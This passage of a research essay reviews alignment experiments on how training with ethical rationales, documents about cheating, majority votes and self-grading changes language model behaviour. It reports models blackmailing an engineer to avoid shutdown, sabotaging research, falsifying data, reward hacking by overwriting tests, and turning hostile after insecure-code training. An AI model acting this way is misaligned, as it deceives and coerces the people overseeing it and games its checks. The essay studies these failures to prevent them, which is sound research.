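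The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think it is almost certainly not why the most advanced models cheat today. But they warn that any training that makes a model think more about cheating might have a similar effect, no matter how well the trainers detect the cheating.

Context had a related effect when models were trained on insecure code. Models fine-tuned to slip security flaws into their code can become hostile to people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both sets of examples, but the users' requests in the second set gave an innocent reason for writing it.

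### Training on ethical reasons

Training a model on good reasons can change its later choices more than training it on good behaviour alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. In other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

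The researchers had Claude write responses to thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only those in which it resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. For some versions of the training set, they also told Claude to care about honesty, transparency or human oversight while it wrote, then deleted those instructions before training. These responses discussed ethics and values more often but were filtered for the same behaviour.

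| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resists temptation, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In a typical response written without the extra instructions, Claude refused to sabotage a rival system for inspecting boats and mostly analyzed the boats' safety and its own goals. In one written with the instructions, it refused to falsify performance data and explained that it opposed deception and had to work within the rules. It also planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

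The filter ensured that Claude never took the bait, but the better-reasoned responses may also have contained better actions, such as reporting a problem openly. We therefore can't be certain that the reasons alone caused the difference between 15% and 3%. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

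Deleting the instructions probably helped too, for the same reason it caused harm in the programming experiment. Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse, placing an instruction to be ruthless before highly ethical responses during training, and this reduced misbehaviour further. Ethical text is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so training on it should change the weights more.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that the training taught something general. In those examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude explains why the decision is difficult and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Training on such conversations reduced misbehaviour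 in the tests, where Claude was under pressure and could act on its own, and it took far fewer examples.

The advice model also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test, such as whether to commit blackmail, improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit.

In the final step of writing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

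The reasons in these experiments were explanations addressed to the user, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode. Before the advice training, when Claude chose blackmail in response to the threat of shutdown, it often argued that its goal justified doing so. Afterward, it considered five possible responses and rejected blackmail as manipulative. The reasons and choices changed together, as the theory predicts, but the researchers didn't alter the reasons to test whether the choices would change too. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

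### Explaining the same behaviour differently

A stricter way to hold behaviour fixed is to fine-tune on identical examples and change only the documents the model is trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which describes how a model should behave and why, before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their earlier documents discussed different specs.

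This shows that a model can learn different lessons from the same actions, depending on what else it has learned. It is less clear that the documents worked by explaining the actions, because they also described values directly, and a model might adopt those values with little help from the later examples.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents could improve a model's behaviour even when the documents had little in common with the tests. After they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and included the characters' thoughts, so they conveyed reasons along with actions. The researchers don't know whether the thoughts were essential, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.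 In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a new comparison of training methods, but it is consistent with the finding that training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on the broader audit. It is also a reason not to assume that a model trained on good reasons will apply them everywhere. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* came from iterating over many versions of the training data, and the tests covered only a limited range of situations.

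Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model makes more of its decisions without written reasoning, training on reasons could still influence those decisions, but reading the rationale would be a worse way to check whether it had.

The style of reasoning can also affect later choices. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training models on maths can weaken their safety, and links this to reasoning patterns that minimise effort. These patterns don't lead to wrong answers or contain harmful information, so a filter that removes both would miss the problem. Maths training changed neurons (small units of the network) that were important for safety more than it changed comparison neurons. The overlap between gains in maths and losses in safety was greater in models trained on the effort-minimising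 patterns.

### Documents about cheating

If a model can learn to cheat from suspect reasoning, it might also learn to cheat just from reading about cheating. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025, in an experiment that Hu, Wright and colleagues describe as preliminary in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task.

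The researchers generated two large sets of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks, and the other a world in which it never does. Both discussed reward hacking at length but contained no examples of a model doing it. After training on one of the sets, models attempted tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The table gives results for two models, one labelled XL and the other from Anthropic's Haiku family. "Reasoning" is the share of responses in which the model reasoned about how to get a high reward.

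| | XL: hacking | XL: reasoning | Haiku: hacking | Haiku: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude often reward hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude never reward hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Describing the model's supposed motives was therefore enough to change both its reasoning and its behaviour, although two smaller models only partly followed this pattern. One did not hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the other did not hack less after reading that Claude doesn't.

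The last row shows that reasoning about rewards need not lead to hacking. In the XL model, the documents about an honest Claude made reward-seeking reasoning more common but hacking rarer. Hu and colleagues note that some of these documents describe following the user's intent as the best way to earn a high reward. The model's conclusions about rewards therefore seem to matter more than how often it reasons about them. The same may be true in the programming experiment, where a rationale in which the model identifies a faulty test and refuses to satisfy it could be a good training example.

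On political questions that tested whether the model would tell users what they wanted to hear, some of the documents' effects remained even when the model had to answer immediately. Training on text about reasons can therefore change a later choice without the model first writing a new rationale.

Later training weakened the effects. After further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. More realistic training removed this difference and most of the increase in deception, though some smaller effects remained.

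The surviving effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on supplied examples. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, which already reflects what it has learned. Self-training would have the same weakness. *Countdown-Code* similarly found that cheating learned from a few fine-tuning examples returned during reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

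The experiment used far more text on the subject than a model's training data would normally include, with 92 million tokens in one set of documents and 150 million in the other. The documents described Claude but did not explain particular choices, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rationales.

### People who defend a choice they did not make

Psychologists have run a closer version of the ideal experiment on people. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked participants for their political opinions, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. One group just had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to argue for them. Both groups' opinions later shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift lasted at least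 a week, but it was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. Both groups saw the same kind of false answers, so justifying them seems to have caused the larger shift. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization Is Rational*, argues that such learning can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often guide people well without their knowing why. By working out which beliefs and desires would make an action sensible, people can turn that hidden knowledge into reasons they can use elsewhere. This works only if the original action was a good guide. Participants learn nothing about politics from an answer that an experimenter has secretly reversed, so their arguments for it spread an error, while justifying a correct answer at least starts from something true.

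## When the loop confirms itself

People in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment argued for an altered answer once, whereas a model in self-training may generate rationales for the same answer in every round. Each round's rationales and answers become training text for the next. The effect of this repetition depends mostly on how the trainers choose which attempts to keep.

### Repeating one choice

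Suppose a model can take $5 or $10, and the trainers want it to get as much money as possible. It writes a rationale before each choice, and at first it takes the $5 in 60% of attempts and the $10 in 40%. In a third of the attempts where it takes the $5, the rationale contains the false premise that the $10 bill is counterfeit, so this premise appears in 20% of all attempts. In each round, the model makes many attempts, a program selects or weights them, and training makes the model reproduce the resulting mix.

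If the program keeps every attempt, the expected share of $10 choices stays at 40%. The actual share drifts because each round is a random sample. With 100 attempts per round, it typically moves by about 5 points in the first round. Once it reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there, since the model no longer produces the other option. Reaching one of these limits takes about 135 rounds on average, and in 40% of runs the model ends up always choosing the $10.

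If the program keeps only the attempts that match the majority, the model always takes the $5 after one round, and the share of attempts containing the counterfeit premise rises from 20% to 33%. Because the model never takes the $10, it gets no evidence that the bill is real.

Now suppose the program weights each attempt by the money it actually earned. The average payoff is 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $10 = $7, so the share of $10 choices becomes 0.4 × 10/7, or 57%. One more round raises it to 73%, and the counterfeit premise falls to 9% of attempts. This update follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for a trait that spreads because its carriers have more offspring. Hwang and Hwang (2026) note in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that reinforcement learning over a fixed set of actions approximates this equation.

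Payoffs can't correct the model's choices if it never takes the $10, because multiplying a share of zero leaves it at zero. A very small share can delay correction for a long time. If the model takes the $10 once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts per round, about 63 rounds will pass on average before it first takes the $10.

Real training usually changes a model more gradually than this majority filter does. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the ideal update under a standard training objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, the share of $5 choices rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92% over three rounds. Weighting by payoff changes only the source of the scores, so the odds still double each round, but in favour of the $10.

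He et al. prove that a model trained this way converges on always giving its initial majority answer, right or wrong, as long as the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. In He et al.'s formula for the end state, rationales that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and all others disappear. In this idealised case, a sound argument for the $5 has no advantage over the story about the counterfeit bill.

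### Early gains from majority votes

Training on majority votes requires questions but no answer key. The model attempts each question many times, and every attempt that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the training questions are also the test questions.

Training a model on its own majority votes often works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on new contest problems as it had been before training. On two of the sets, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while a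 model trained on the true answers kept improving.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. The model's attempts increasingly agreed with one another even as their accuracy declined. They tried many settings and five kinds of reward based on the model's own agreement or confidence, and nearly all eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

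A model can gain accuracy in this way without learning to solve anything new. Suppose it answers eight problems correctly 60% of the time and two others 30% of the time, and on those two it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If it always gives its most common answer to each problem, its average rises to 80%, although its accuracy on the two harder problems falls from 30% to zero.

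This seems to describe much of the early gain. He et al. trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to be right or wrong. Hwang and Hwang used 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single attempts from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to what the model would score by always giving the answer that was initially most common. The accuracy of the majority answers did not rise.

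Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how three models performed on individual problems from two maths benchmarks. The models got worse on 21.6% of the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Average accuracy can hide these losses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, but its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because its gains on other problems were larger. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse on only 0.8%.

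Whether a model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set lets the model memorise a few answers without changing much else. Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so larger models might last longer before they collapse.

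### When the majority is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways a majority vote can be wrong. The model may usually give the right answer but happen to give a wrong one more often in a particular batch, which becomes less likely with more attempts. Or the model may favour a wrong answer overall, in which case more attempts make the vote more consistently wrong.

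In the example with the two bills, the $10 would win a majority by luck about 21% of the time with 15 attempts, but only 2% of the time with 101. The larger vote measures the model's preference more accurately, but here that preference is wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside supervision, nobody can generally detect or correct such an error. Their method therefore only reduces the harm from unlucky batches.

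A model most needs to improve on hard questions, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder. It recommends giving more weight to answers that an outside tool has checked. *TRUER* (2026) classified every error in the majority-vote reward during one training run on MATH-500. By the end of training, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were missing rewards for correct ones.

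Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. Early in training, the correct answer still received about 58% of the votes on these problems, but by the last third it received almost none. Once the model's performance on a problem started to decline, it rarely recovered.

Exploration solves the problem for a simple learner that never tries the ten, but here it can only keep the alternatives from disappearing. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration doesn't change the order of the answers if it treats them all alike, so the right answer can at best draw level with a wrong favourite.

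One of their cases can be solved exactly. Suppose there are n possible answers, the reward is the chance that another attempt gives the same answer, and a term of strength c pulls the model towards giving every answer equally often. If c is below 1/n, the model nearly always settles on the answer it initially favoured. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up choosing at random. Between these values, which of the two happens depends on where the model starts. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28.

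They also tested a bonus for rare answers on their 128 maths problems. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model gave almost the same answer every time on 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess. With the bonus, this happened on at most 2%. The table shows what the model gained and lost.

| | Before training | Votes only | Votes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
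| At least one correct answer in 32 attempts | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate scoring model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers available, but something else had to select them. When a separate scoring model did the selecting, the best results came from the untrained model.

Training on wrong majorities isn't always harmful overall. He and colleagues trained a Qwen-family model on 32 problems selected because the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes were correct, yet accuracy on other contest problems had improved. They suggest that becoming more decisive still helps on problems where the model already favours the right answer. However, some Qwen models improve at maths even when their rewards are random, so the votes may not explain the gain.

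### What happens to the reasons

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Their model came close to doing this after it collapsed, writing an essentially random string of tokens followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a less extreme result. Training on majority votes ruined a model's maths scores but left its performance on programming and general knowledge about the same. Its reasoning still had a largely normal structure, but the model put a wrong, consistent answer in the final-answer box.

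In both cases, the answer no longer depended on the reasoning. Majority voting compares only final answers, so training can increase agreement without making the reasons more persuasive. A false premise may help a wrong answer win early on, as the counterfeit story does for the $5. But once the model gives a stock answer regardless of what it has written, its rationales no longer drive its choices. None of these experiments tested when that happens by editing the rationales during training.

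Better reasoning at the start may delay the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained on very few problems, on partly wrong answers, or on rewards derived from the models' own outputs. The models that improved on new problems tended to be those whose reasoning already supported their answers. The Llama models usually did not improve on new problems. They reached high training rewards quickly, often with reasoning that did not justify the answer.

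The researchers then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on explicit reasoning and, in the most successful version, also trained it further on mathematical text. The model improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not work. A model that reaches its answers through reasoning may therefore be less likely to fall into empty agreement. However, Rahman and colleagues judged whether the reasoning logically supported the answer, not whether it caused the model to give that answer.

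### Scores the model gives itself

A model can also grade each answer directly, which makes its judgement of reasons matter more. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou kept accuracy low by using an answer format that discouraged reasoning. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted.

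| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model accepted as correct | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The model had learned to produce wrong answers that were easier to accept. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Models from other families also accepted many of the mistakes. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

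The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer hadn't helped, apparently because the proposed answer influenced the recomputation. The judge's reasoning was then a post-hoc justification of the proposed answer, much like a rationale written with a hint.

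The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In this experiment, the model was wrong at most about 7% of the time when it worked out its own answer as a judge. On a question it usually gets wrong, its independent answer might repeat the mistake. The danger is smaller when the model already answers well, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The gap fell to between 9 and 13 points when Zhou let the model reason before answering.

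Training a model on its own scores can also work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The expression takes some search to find but only arithmetic to check. The model's judgments of its answers became less accurate after about 200 steps, as training produced wrong answers that it accepted, but their accuracy later recovered. The model kept getting better at solving new puzzles, unlike a model rewarded for confidence.

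### Choices without an answer key

Advice and value judgements usually can't be compared with a correct answer or easily checked. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) makes the same point about creative writing and open-ended dialogue. Developers often train a separate reward model on human preferences for such tasks, but the paper warns that these models tend to learn stylistic features, such as length, instead of quality. In its tests, written grading criteria made every judge harder to fool with length, formatting or tone.

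Using the model as its own judge introduces another bias. *Semantic Voting* (2025) warns that models tend to prefer their own writing, which makes the reward easier to exploit. Voting is also difficult because two pieces of advice seldom have identical wording. A method described by He and colleagues groups answers by meaning and gives higher rewards to those in larger groups. For advice, this would presumably favour whatever the model usually recommends.

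Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job and start a bakery. The model usually recommends staying, and writes that new bakeries nearly always close within a year. If the person takes the advice, nobody finds out how the bakery would have done, and even asking the person a year later would only show how staying turned out. If the model then grades its own advice, it may accept the claim about bakeries for the same reason it made the claim.

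Outside evidence can still correct part of this reasoning. Statistics on how long bakeries survive would test the factual claim, whatever the person decided, but they wouldn't settle whether security matters more than independence. Howe and Carroll could train a model to prefer either the safe option or the risky one, and nothing in the questions made either preference correct.

Training on the majority answer can do damage here even if no answer is wrong. If a model recommends staying in 60% of its attempts and leaving in 40%, that split may reflect a real disagreement about what matters. Training that makes the recommendation unanimous removes the disagreement, although nobody has learned anything new about bakeries or the person.

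### How close this comes to the five-and-ten problem

No one seems to have compared self-training of language models with the five-and-ten problem, so the analogy still needs testing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* comes closest, but it concerns an idealised learner. In it, Garrabrant treats the learner's unsettled bets and the spurious proofs as the same phenomenon, because in both cases the agent never observes the result of the action it doesn't take.

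Reasoning can confirm itself only if the reasons concern the agent's own options and cause its choice. Whether this happens depends more on the task than on the training method. "The ten is counterfeit" is a claim about what would follow if the model chose differently, as is "asking the user for permission will only annoy them", which a model might write when it works as an agent. A mistake about the length of a road is not that kind of claim. Claims about the options can affect the choice only if the model relies on its rationale.

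The training method matters more for the other two conditions: that the choice shields the reasoning from refutation, and that nothing outside corrects it.

For answers, STaR with an answer key meets neither condition. The key marks a wrong answer as wrong however often the model gives it, and the hint reveals the right answer even if the model would never have tried it. Without hints, errors remain on questions the model never solves, but training doesn't directly reinforce them. Bad reasons can survive training more easily than bad answers. For example, the rationale about capital cities and the courthouse can pass the filter in every round.

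Rewarding a model based on checked answers corrects a wrong preference as long as the model still sometimes tries the better option. If it stops trying that option, its own choices keep it from learning about the reward that is still available. This is the ordinary form of a spurious counterfactual, and it can develop during training even if the model tried both options at the start.

Majority votes come closest to meeting both conditions, because there is no outside key and trying the rejected option doesn't help. An attempt that takes the ten gets a reward of 0 for disagreeing with the others, and training makes the ten less likely. The prediction that the ten will score worse is true because the model usually takes the five. This is closer to the spurious proof, where taking the five made the claim about the ten true, than to a simple lack of feedback, although here the claim about the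 money is still false.

*5 and 10*, a LessWrong discussion, covers a similar problem. In an informal version, an agent that knows it wants money must choose between $5 and $10. It supposes that it will take the $5, infers that the $5 must be worth more, and takes it. Majority voting likewise treats how often the model chooses an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

Unlike the proof-based agent, a trained model doesn't prove anything about itself, and Löb's theorem plays no part in its training. The theorem leads the proof-based agent to take the five regardless of how the agent would otherwise have chosen. Majority training could settle on either bill, depending on which one the model took more often at the start. If the model had started by taking the ten 60% of the time, the same procedure would have fixed it on the ten.

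Another difference is that sampling builds in exploration. The model draws its tokens at random, so it can't predict when it will try the rejected option, and Demski and Garrabrant require exploration to be unpredictable in this way. When answers are checked, this exploration is often enough to break the loop. It fails when the rejected option becomes too rare to appear, or when the reward comes from the model's own preferences.

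Economics offers a better comparison for many of these loops. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes players who each respond as well as they can to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, but they may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. No player sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, however often the game repeats. Such an equilibrium requires no proofs or self-reference, and it fits a model that has stopped trying the ten.

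In a later paper, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (2008), Fudenberg and Levine contrast two kinds of mistaken belief. A policymaker who wrongly expects a new policy to work will adopt it and see it fail. But when a mistaken belief keeps people from acting, they don't see the evidence against it, and they may never escape it unless they experiment enough. So if payoffs come from outside, a model that overrates an option will tend to try it and be corrected by the result, while one that underrates an option may keep avoiding it. Majority voting removes this difference, because a model that usually chooses an overrated option will keep getting rewarded for it.
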